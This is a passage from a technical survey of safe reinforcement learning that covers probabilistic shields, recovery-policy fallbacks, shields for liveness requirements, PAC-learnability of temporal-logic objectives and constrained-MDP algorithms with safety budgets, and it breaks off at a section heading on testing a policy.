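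They prove that this shield is "sound and optimal". Sound means every policy the shield allows meets the limit for every choice of probabilities within the ranges. Optimal means that for every policy that meets the limit under all those choices, the shield allows one that earns at least as much reward, apart from an error. This error disappears if the shield's risk values are exact. When the shield uses a simplified model, optimality also requires that each history in that model correspond to only one real history.

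A shield is optimal only relative to the ranges used to build it. If a shortcut has a 0.5% risk of a fall but the range extends to 1.3%, a shield with a 1% limit blocks the shortcut even though its true risk is below the limit.

To compute the ranges, a simulator samples many outcomes for each state and action, and a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the counts into a range for each transition probability. If each range misses the true probability with probability at most $\tau$, and there are $\psi$ possible transitions, then all the ranges are correct with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. For example, with 10,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the range for a robot's slip probability extends up to about 1.3% after 1,000 trials without a slip, and up to about 0.06% after 20,000.

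Sampling alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions can occur, or know a minimum probability for those that do. For example, if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 5%, and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 95%, no other outcome is possible.

With 95% confidence, the ranges are all correct, and if they are, every policy used in training meets the risk limit. This final guarantee does not cover the sampling, which has to include dangerous actions. Those actions are harmless in a simulator, but the simulator must then match the real environment.

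Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, too few samples made the probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, which is enough to reveal large failures but too few to confirm a limit of a few per cent.

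### RECREG: falling back on a recovery policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy is trained only to avoid a violation. At step $t$, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the task policy's action and follows the recovery policy from then on. If this probability is below a small limit $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The step limits add up to at most the whole-run limit $\epsilon$, so a 1% limit over 100 steps could give each step 0.01%.

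Their safety theorem bounds the total risk by $\epsilon$ if the recovery policy's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. The proof omits a case. Suppose the robot starts on a wet floor, where even the recovery policy has a 0.9% chance of slipping. This exceeds the step limit, so the recovery policy acts and usually reaches dry floor. The task policy can then take 99 further risks of just under 0.01% each. The total risk is almost 1.9%, although every condition of the theorem holds. A correct bound is the recovery policy's starting risk plus the sum of the step limits, so a designer can restore the guarantee by lowering the step limits.

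With that correction, the strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known exactly, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- If the agent estimates them from experience, the guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has visited every state and action often enough.
- If the agent learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

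All three also assume that if an action is too risky, the risk shows up within a fixed number of steps $H$. For example, a submarine that fails to surface runs out of oxygen within a known time.

The number of visits required when the agent estimates the probabilities grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ is the chance of a bad estimate, and $\epsilon'$ is an error margin smaller than the step limit. With 1,000 states, $H = 10$ and a step limit of 0.01%, each state and action needs more than ten trillion visits. No agent will make that many, and nothing protects it while it tries.

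In practice, RECREG did much better than this worst case. It reached the required safety level in almost every test in small simulated environments, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger of these environments. When the probabilities were known, it also earned more reward than the allowance-based shield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. They attribute the difference to the allowance method's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. In the media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety was 95.1% against a required 96%, a gap within the statistical error.

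They also combined RECREG with a neural network that learns to predict the game *Seaquest*. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and monitoring this rule takes 31 states. The agent scored higher than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate. Guaranteeing safety for this version would require proving that the network's predictions are accurate enough.

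### Judging whole behaviours instead of single steps

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start from an earlier kind of shield that uses written rules and sensor readings to estimate whether the next action is safe. It needs no model of the environment, but it looks only one step ahead. They extend it to options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option $o$ that lasts $T_o$ steps is

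$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} \Pr(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

An option made of ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. The agent learns an option's safety from experience, by comparing its estimate before each step with the safety of that step and its estimate afterwards.

The theorem in this case concerns the estimate of each option's safety. If every option ends within a fixed number of steps, the equation for its safety has exactly one solution, and repeated updates with the true transition probabilities reach it. The number of violations has no guaranteed limit, because the shield makes dangerous options less likely without blocking them. It multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If the agent would choose a 10%-safe option nine times out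 of ten and a 90%-safe option otherwise, the shielded agent still picks the dangerous option half the time.

The experiments used a simulated city in which pedestrians block the shortest route at school time. On the larger map, an agent that learned the safety estimates during training had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options, and 83% fewer than one trained with a penalty for violations. When the estimates were learned in advance, violations were close to zero, but learning them also requires experience of the dangerous options. The tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors.

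### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, in *SPoRt* (2025), obtain a numerical limit without a model of the environment. They start from a base policy that already has a low violation rate, and require the new policy to choose each action at most $\alpha$ times as often as the base policy would in the same state. For a run of $T$ steps, the environment's probabilities cancel:

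$$\frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(\text{run})}{\Pr_{\text{base}}(\text{run})} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \le \alpha^T.$$

Adding up all the runs that violate the requirement gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

The bound applies throughout the new policy's training, because the agent replaces any policy that exceeds the ratio with the nearest one that stays within it. It does not apply to the base policy's training, and it assumes that the environment stays the same.

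In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without touching a hazard. About 10,000 test runs showed, with very high confidence, that the base policy failed at most 0.9% of the time. With $\alpha = 1.12$, the bound on the new policy's failure rate was about 10%, and the average time to the goal fell from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. At $\alpha = 1.25$, the bound reached 100% and became useless. For a 100-step episode, the bound would reach 100% at about $\alpha = 1.05$.

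The bound is very conservative. A policy trained with $\alpha = 100$ reached the goal in 12.0 steps on average, and 1,000 test runs indicated that it fails at most about 2.5% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers only a small part of the improvement that seems safe in practice.

Cloete and colleagues state that the method extends beyond never-properties to any requirement expressible in LTL. Their experiment does not show this, because its requirement has a deadline, which makes it a never-property. The proof does cover more than never-properties, since it works for any requirement that can be judged from a finished episode of fixed length, such as "the robot returns to its charger at some point during the episode".

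The bound does not extend to an eventually-property without a deadline. Suppose the base policy heads home with probability 1% at each step and otherwise stays out. It eventually gets home with probability one. A policy that always stays out has a ratio of $1/0.99$, or about 1.01, yet it never gets home. Over $T$ steps, the base policy fails with probability $0.99^T$, and multiplying by $\alpha^T$ gives exactly 1, so the bound is correct for every finite episode but gives no useful guarantee for an infinite run. Test runs also could not be used to estimate the base failure rate, since no finite run violates such a requirement.

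### What a new requirement costs

If a designer adds a rule after training, the amount of new work depends on what the method learned in the first place.

| Method | What carries over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance-based shield with exact probabilities | The model | Monitor, minimum risks and policy |
| Robust shield | The samples and ranges | Monitor, minimum risks and policy |
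| RECREG with a known or estimated model | The model or visit counts | Monitor, recovery policy and task policy |
| RECREG without a model | Any stored experience | Monitor, risk estimates and both policies |
| Option shielding | The options and any stored experience | Safety rules, option estimates and the policy that picks options |
| SPoRt | The recorded base runs, the ratio limit and the new policy | A count of how many base runs break the new rule |

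The models and records can be reused for a new rule only if they include the events in that rule. Samples of a robot's position are enough for a rule about entering the nursery, but not for one about noise.

A robust shield's confidence does not fall as rules are added. The 95% is the confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the calculations for all the rules are correct. SPoRt's ratio limit also does not depend on the rule, so the same limit preserves, up to the factor $\alpha^T$, every requirement on single episodes that the base policy already meets. But if the base policy often breaks a new rule, the designer needs a new base policy.

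Several never-properties can share one risk limit. The designer joins them into a single rule, as for a zero-risk shield, and limits the chance of breaking any of them. Separate limits, such as 1% for collisions and 5% for broken plates, are harder to guarantee. The proofs for the allowance-based and robust shields cover only one requirement with one limit, and even if each limit can be met on its own, there may be no policy that meets both. Applying the 1% limit to the joined rule would satisfy both limits, but would also block policies that break plates 4% of the time, which the designer was willing to accept.

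## Requirements that something must eventually happen

Suppose a household robot must keep returning to its charger. In LTL, this requirement is $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charging}$, which means that at every step, another charge is still to come. No finite record can show a violation of this eventually-property, because the robot could still charge later.

An ordinary shield therefore never blocks any action for this requirement. The shield calculation starts from the monitor's error state, but this monitor has none, so the winning region contains every state. For example, the shield lets the robot roll down a staircase that it cannot climb.

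A designer can deal with the staircase by having a program compute the states from which the robot can always get back to its charger, then using a shield to enforce the never-property "do not leave these states". This does not guarantee that the robot will return to its charger, because it could circle the living room forever without leaving these states.

It is hard to do better without blocking too many actions. A maximally permissive winning strategy allows every action that some successful strategy could use. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that such a strategy, where one exists, can serve directly as a shield. None exists for the charging requirement. The robot can delay its next charge by any finite number of steps and still succeed, but a shield that allows every finite delay cannot stop the robot from delaying forever.

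### Setting a deadline

The simplest repair is to require a charge within $k$ steps of the last one. The monitor counts the steps since the last charge and reports an error if the count passes $k$. This requirement is a never-property, so an ordinary shield can enforce it. With a deadline of 200 steps and a charger 30 steps away, the shield allows any action for 170 steps and then allows only moves towards the charger.

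The counter multiplies the number of states, so an environment with 1,000 states becomes one with about 200,000. Someone also has to choose the deadline $k$. A short deadline wastes the robot's time, but with a long one the battery may run out before the deadline arrives.

Adding a deadline can also make an otherwise achievable guarantee impossible. Suppose each attempt to dock with the charger fails with probability 0.1. The robot will eventually dock with probability one, but it could fail any number of times in a row, so a zero-risk shield has no winning region for any $k$. A shield that allows a little risk could still work, since the probability of five failures in a row is 0.00001.

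### Relying on the environment to cooperate

GR(1) specifications, short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", need no deadline. Instead, they state what the agent may expect from its environment:

$$\Big(\theta^{e} \wedge \mathbf{G}\rho^{e} \wedge \bigwedge_i \mathbf{GF}\,J^{e}_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^{s} \wedge \mathbf{G}\rho^{s} \wedge \bigwedge_j \mathbf{GF}\,J^{s}_j\Big).$$

The left side contains assumptions about the environment and the right side contains guarantees about the agent. On each side, $\theta$ describes the initial state, $\rho$ gives rules for every step, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often. A program can compute a strategy for such a specification in polynomial time, whereas for full LTL the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

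In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields from GR(1) specifications and use them during and after training. In one example, a mine pump must run after the water gets high but stay off after a methane reading, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that two steps of pumping clear high water, and that high water and methane never occur together.

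They then add a requirement that high water must always eventually clear. The specification checker reports that no strategy can guarantee this, since methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. The designer therefore has to add an assumption that, again and again, the methane clears for at least two steps in a row.

The shield guarantees less than the specification requires. A controller computed from the specification would follow a strategy that makes progress. The shield only keeps the agent in states where such a strategy exists, and lets the agent choose among the allowed actions. Georgescu and colleagues write that progress remains achievable but is "strictly not enforced". A shield like this would keep the household robot off the staircase but would not stop it from circling endlessly.

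Their main contribution deals with assumptions that turn out to be false. If methane and high water do occur together, the original rules require the pump to be both on and off. The software then pauses the agent and repairs the specification in three steps:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If not, it finds a way in which the environment could force a failure, and weakens the guarantees until the agent can meet them.

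In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the agent can meet the repaired guarantees from its current state, as long as the new assumptions hold. The proof does not limit how much a repair can weaken the guarantees. If every stricter repair fails, the software can end up with a guarantee that is trivially true.

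The repair also cannot respond to the failure of an assumption that something happens again and again. No finite record can prove that methane will never clear again, so the software can only issue a warning after a long wait.

In the experiments, agents trained while the assumptions held and then faced conditions that broke them. These are the results for the mine, where success means obeying the repaired rules and a reward closer to zero is better:

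| Method | Success in training | Success in testing | Reward in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Fixed shield enforcing both original rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Shield with repair | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

In *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast partway through each test. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and dropped the goals of reaching divers at two of the depths. With the repairing shield, the agent never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average. It scored 76 with a shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start, and it failed every time with one that kept the old model.

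Success in both experiments depended only on never-properties. For *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues left out the goal of reaching divers because the shield cannot enforce it. The results therefore support repairing never-properties but do not measure how reliably the agents made progress.

### Pushing a trained policy towards its goal

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields, called STARs, that do enforce progress. They work for every omega-regular requirement, meaning any requirement that a finite-state machine reading an infinite run can recognise. This includes everything that LTL can express.

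Each shield uses a template with three parts. The first lists actions the agent must never take, the second lists actions it must eventually stop taking, and the third contains "live groups" of actions. If the agent keeps returning to places where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives an example of a live group. An agent at $a$ must visit $c$ or $d$ again and again, but it can also go to $b$, where an opponent can send it back to $a$. The live group contains the moves from $a$ to $c$ and from $a$ to $d$. The agent may go to $b$ as often as it likes, as long as it also keeps moving to $c$ or $d$.

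To enforce this, the shield counts the number of times $n$ that the agent has been in such a place since it last took one of the group's actions. It adds $\gamma n$ to the probability of each action in the group, where the operator chooses $\gamma$, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

Suppose that whenever the robot is in the hall, its policy heads for the charger with probability 2% and otherwise stays out. With $\gamma = 0.1$, after ten visits to the hall without heading for the charger, that probability rises to

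$$\frac{0.02 + 0.1 \times 10}{1 + 0.1 \times 10} = 51\%.$$

With $\theta = 0.1$, the shield removes the option of staying out after 88 such visits, or after 18 if the operator raises $\gamma$ to 0.5. This is in effect a deadline measured in visits to the hall instead of steps. The operator can change it while the robot is running, for example when the battery is low.

Anand and colleagues prove that every run starting in the winning region meets the requirement. A second version of the template models the environment as random instead of hostile, and its guarantee holds with probability one. This version can handle the robot that sometimes fails to dock. Both versions require knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

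The shield can also keep the reward as close to the original policy's as the operator wants, if $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are small enough and certain conditions hold. For average reward, one condition is that the robot can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, a policy that gives every action a positive probability returns to the charger again and again with probability one, even without a shield. These returns may be very rare, so the practical benefit of the shield is to make them more frequent.

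Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids, in which a robot had learned to collect reward without regard to the places it was supposed to keep visiting. For a similar average reward, the robot visited those places much more often with the shield than when its policy was simply made more random. Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits but reduced the reward, especially when the required places were far from the rewarding ones. They also used the shield to steer a simulated lunar lander towards its landing pad, although the lander had been trained only to touch down safely. For this test they provide recordings but no success rates.

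STARs correct policies that an agent has already learned, so their guarantee does not cover training. The counting rule uses only the policy's current probabilities, so it might also work while the policy is changing, but Anand and colleagues do not prove this.

An operator can add another requirement while the robot is running. The software merges the templates and resolves any conflicts, and the guarantee still holds if the robot is in a state from which it can meet all the requirements together. Goals that the robot must achieve again and again often combine easily because it can alternate between them. If the robot can retrace any path, adding a new place to visit never reduces the set of states from which it can succeed.

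### Why a learner needs outside knowledge

These shields all start from a list of possible transitions. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask what an agent can learn without such a list. They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard, which requires the learner to produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

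An LTL requirement is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Charge within 200 steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, but "eventually charge" is not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Each is a house where a robot stands in a hall with two doors. In the first house, each attempt at the left door leads to the charger with probability $p$, and each attempt at the right door leads into a pit with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays in the hall. In the second house, the doors are swapped. In either house, with probability one, a robot that always tries the correct door eventually reaches the charger, and a robot that always tries the wrong door eventually falls into the pit.

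Suppose the learner tries the doors $N$ times before choosing a policy. With probability at least $(1-p)^N$, it never leaves the hall and so has no information about which house it is in. Whatever policy it then chooses, there is at least one house where its chance of having found a near-optimal policy is no more than a half. In that house, it fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. This must not exceed $\delta$, so

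$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, the learner needs at least 161 attempts if $p$ is 1%, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner does not know $p$, no number of attempts is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms in an environment like this, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

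The theorem also applies to requirements that something must never happen, with no time limit. In the same two houses, the correct door keeps the robot out of the pit forever, and the wrong one eventually leads into it. A learner that knows nothing in advance therefore cannot get a PAC guarantee for "never fall into the pit". This does not contradict the guarantees for shields, because a shield's model would already include the possibility of reaching the pit through the wrong door, and the shield would block that door before the robot tried it.

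In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner can be ruined by its first mistake. Here, the learner can reset after every mistake. The theorem holds even if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, because it cannot tell when it has tried enough.

A deadline removes this difficulty. Suppose the robot only has to stay out of the pit for 1,000 steps. If $p$ is one in a million, choosing the wrong door raises the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, so the mistake hardly matters. If $p$ is large enough to matter, the learner can detect the difference between the doors in a predictable number of attempts.

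*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises this argument. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores that differ by at most $\epsilon$. Discounted reward meets this condition because rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the total.

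### Telling the learner how long to watch

Another solution is to give the learner more information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that one extra number, the recurrence time, is enough for every omega-regular requirement.

If a policy always picks the same action in the same state, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ is the number of steps needed for the run to visit every state in such a set at least twice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest value over all such policies. A run of length $T$ therefore usually shows what the agent will do forever. In the example with two doors, a smaller $p$ means a larger $T$.

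Until the algorithm has tried an action often enough in a given state, it treats that action as certain to lead to success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for $T$ steps from the starting state, and updates its estimates. It stops when it has tried every action often enough in all the states that the policy can reach within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy's chance of success is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples grows only polynomially with $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the numbers of states and actions.

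The number of samples required is still large. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid that also contained a trap. Together with the monitor, this environment had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and even then it only guarantees a success probability within 30 percentage points of the best. The algorithm took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues found the best policy in every run they observed, which suggests that far fewer samples would be enough.

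The recurrence time is itself usually unknown. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and $|S|$ the number of states, then

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

If $p_{\min}$ in the grid is 0.2, this bound is about 20 billion steps, although the true value is 19.

The guarantee also does not make the agent safe while it learns. The algorithm rates untried actions as perfect, so the agent seeks them out, including those that lead into the trap. The agent must be able to start again after each attempt.

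*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) presents a method that limits how badly an agent performs during learning. Regret is the difference between the best possible probability of success and that of the current policy, summed over $K$ episodes. The paper proves that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, although the total number of extra failures can keep growing. If the regret were exactly $\sqrt{K}$, the agent would have about 100 extra failures in 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in a million. The method needs resets and a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

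Without any such knowledge, guarantees hold only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that an agent can learn any omega-regular requirement in the limit. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a stronger result for reaching a goal. Their algorithm works in stages, starting with a guess of 1/2 for the minimum probability and halving it at each stage. With probability one, every policy after some stage is optimal. But which stage that is depends on the unknown probabilities, so the learner cannot tell whether it has reached it.

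One specification can combine an eventual goal with a never-property, as in "reach the charger without entering the nursery", and Majumdar and colleagues prove their regret bound first for requirements of this form. Learning guarantees are harder to prove when each requirement has its own limit. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves near-optimal sample bounds for an "again and again" goal with one constraint, assuming a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It leaves multiple constraints and general omega-regular requirements to future work.

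## Limits on several kinds of expected harm

A designer who can accept broken plates in 5% of runs but collisions in only 1% needs two separate limits. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, which adds $m$ cost functions to an ordinary MDP, one for each kind of harm, and gives each a budget. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode, and $V_{c_i}(\pi)$ its expected total of cost $i$, the problem is

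$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le C_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m.$$

A cost can count events, such as broken plates, or measure amounts, such as minutes of noise. A never-property can also be expressed as a cost. If its monitor assigns a cost of 1 only when it first reaches the error state, the expected cost is the probability of violating the property.

The best policy for a constrained MDP may have to act at random. Suppose a robot can rush, which breaks four plates a day on average, or work slowly and break none. If rushing earns more reward and the budget is one plate a day, the best policy rushes with probability 1/4.

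### Putting a price on each harm

Many algorithms replace the budgets with prices. Each cost gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and the agent maximises

$$V_r(\pi) - \sum_{i} \lambda_i\big(V_{c_i}(\pi) - C_i\big).$$

After each round, the algorithm updates every price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(V_{c_i}(\pi) - C_i)\big).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violation, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when it is under.

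Suppose rushing earns the robot 8 more reward per day than working slowly. Rushing is then the better choice as long as the penalty per broken plate is below 2. The penalty starts at 0. Each day of rushing exceeds the budget by three plates, which raises the penalty by 0.3 when $\eta = 0.1$. The robot rushes for seven days and breaks about 28 plates before the penalty reaches 2.1. It then works slowly, which lowers the penalty by 0.1 a day, until rushing is better again. From then on it rushes every fourth day.

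The long-run average is exactly one plate a day, so the price method has found the right mixture. But no single day's policy is that mixture, and every fourth day goes over budget by three plates. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the standard scheme typically converges on average while its individual policies keep oscillating. Most earlier proofs let a cautious episode cancel an unsafe one when adding up violations, so an algorithm could have zero total violation while being unsafe every second episode.

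Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tried to damp the oscillation with a technique from control theory. They adjust the Lagrange multiplier according to the current excess and its rate of change, as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of unknown disturbances and reports less oscillation in simulation. Starting with a higher multiplier does not reliably prevent violations. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested starting values of 0 and 4 in simulated robot navigation, and the Lagrangian method violated the constraint significantly with both, while two methods that restrict each policy update stayed safe.

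### Limiting the total violation

A stricter measure counts only the episodes that exceed the budget:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; V_{c_i}(\pi_k) - C_i\big).$$

Müller and colleagues prove that a modified Lagrange multiplier method keeps this total growing more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. The method shrinks the multipliers slightly at each step and rewards the policy for acting randomly, which makes the policies converge.

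Other methods trade violation against reward at different rates. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits costs at every step instead of over the episode, and bounds both regret and total violation at roughly $\sqrt{K}$. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) sets its cost target below the budget, by a margin that shrinks during training. Its total violation hardly grows with $K$, but its regret can grow as fast as $K^{5/6}$. Over a million episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is a hundred times larger than $\sqrt{K}$, before constants. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) studies agents that must also learn a compact description of their environment, and proves regret of about $K^{3/4}$, again with some violations.

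### Staying within budget from the first episode

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), which Wachi and colleagues singled out for guaranteeing safety during training, allows no violations. It combines caution about costs with optimism about rewards. The agent uses its experience so far to work out which environments are still plausible. It then raises its estimate of each cost enough to cover its uncertainty, and adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has seldom tried. In each episode it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose raised cost estimate is within budget. As long as the true environment is one of the plausible ones, a policy's true expected cost is no higher than its raised estimate, so every policy the agent follows is within budget.

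Early in training, the uncertainty is so large that no policy may pass. The designer therefore has to supply a baseline policy with a known expected cost $C_b$ below the budget $C$. The agent follows the baseline for the first $K_0$ episodes, where, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$K_0 \approx \frac{S^2 A H^4}{(C-C_b)^2}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. One of the tests involved streaming media to a device with limited use of a fast connection. It had 21 states, two actions, ten steps and a margin of 4, for which this expression gives about 550,000 episodes.

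The baseline supplies the outside knowledge needed to avoid the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the experiments, DOPE never exceeded the budget, while an algorithm without the cautious cost estimates exceeded it significantly. However, Bura and colleagues computed the baselines by solving the true environment with a fifth of the budget, so a designer who doesn't know the environment has to find a baseline some other way.

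Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, require only a partial model instead. For a robot arm that can overheat, the model might track how often the motor has run and ignore where the arm is reaching. The algorithm uses this model to compute a policy that is certain to stay within the budget. It also computes a second policy, meant to earn more reward, from everything it has observed, but uses it only if its expected cost fits the budget in every plausible environment. The method has no regret bound, and two of its three variants settled on suboptimal policies in a small test. The variant that reached the best reward kept tightening the budget until the second policy passed the cost check.

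Recent algorithms with a baseline often mix it with the policy they want to explore. Suppose the budget is two plates a day, the baseline breaks one on average, and a new policy might break as many as six. If the robot follows the baseline with probability $q$, the expected number of broken plates is at most $q + 6(1-q)$. This equals the budget at

$$q = \frac{6-2}{6-1} = 0.8.$$

The robot can therefore try the new policy on one day in five, chosen at random, before anyone knows whether it is safe. If there are several budgets, the robot uses the largest $q$ that any of them requires.

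This also shows that "no violation in any episode" can be a weak guarantee, because the expected harm is averaged over the coin flip. On days when the coin selects the new policy, the robot may break six plates on average, three times the budget, and the guarantee still holds.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use this mixing rule in an algorithm called MA-OPS, whose regret depends on two margins. The first, $d$, is the smallest amount by which the baseline is known to meet any of the budgets. The second, $\rho$, is the largest margin that any policy could achieve on all the budgets at once. MA-OPS starts from the baseline, safely searches for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, and then uses that policy as its new baseline.

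The table gives the leading term of each regret bound for large $K$, without constants and logarithms. All the guarantees hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | What the designer must supply | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| AlwaysSafe (Simão and colleagues) | Exact model of the safety-relevant dynamics | No proved bound |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | Baseline and its expected cost | $H^3 S\sqrt{AK}/d$ |
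| DOPE+ | Baseline and its expected cost | $H^{2.5} S\sqrt{AK}/d$ |
| MA-OPS (Zuo and Stradi) | Baseline and upper bounds on its costs | $H^3 S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$ |

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced DOPE+, which estimates costs less pessimistically than DOPE, in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They also found and repaired a small flaw in DOPE's proof, which assumed that a term measuring uncertainty could never increase.

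These bounds all grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) avoids this for environments that are linear in a fixed number of features. Its algorithm stays within the budget in every episode with regret of about $\sqrt{K}$, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm still needs a safe baseline and handles only one budget.

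### What another budget costs the learner

In a constrained MDP, each new requirement adds a cost function with its own budget. A Lagrangian method then needs one more multiplier, and Zuo and Stradi's bound grows only logarithmically with the number of budgets. The larger drawback is that a new budget can reduce the margins but never increase them.

Suppose the robot's baseline meets its existing budgets with a margin of 0.5, and some policy could meet them all with a margin of 1. The designer adds an energy budget that the baseline meets by only 0.05, and the best common margin falls to 0.1. The leading terms in the regret bounds for DOPE+ and MA-OPS both become ten times larger. The MA-OPS bound also has a fixed term for search, proportional to $1/(d\rho)$, which becomes a hundred times larger. Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that stays within budget in every episode has worst-case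 regret of at least order $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$.

If the baseline exceeds the energy budget, the designer needs a new baseline, as with SPoRt.

### Testing a policy before releasing it

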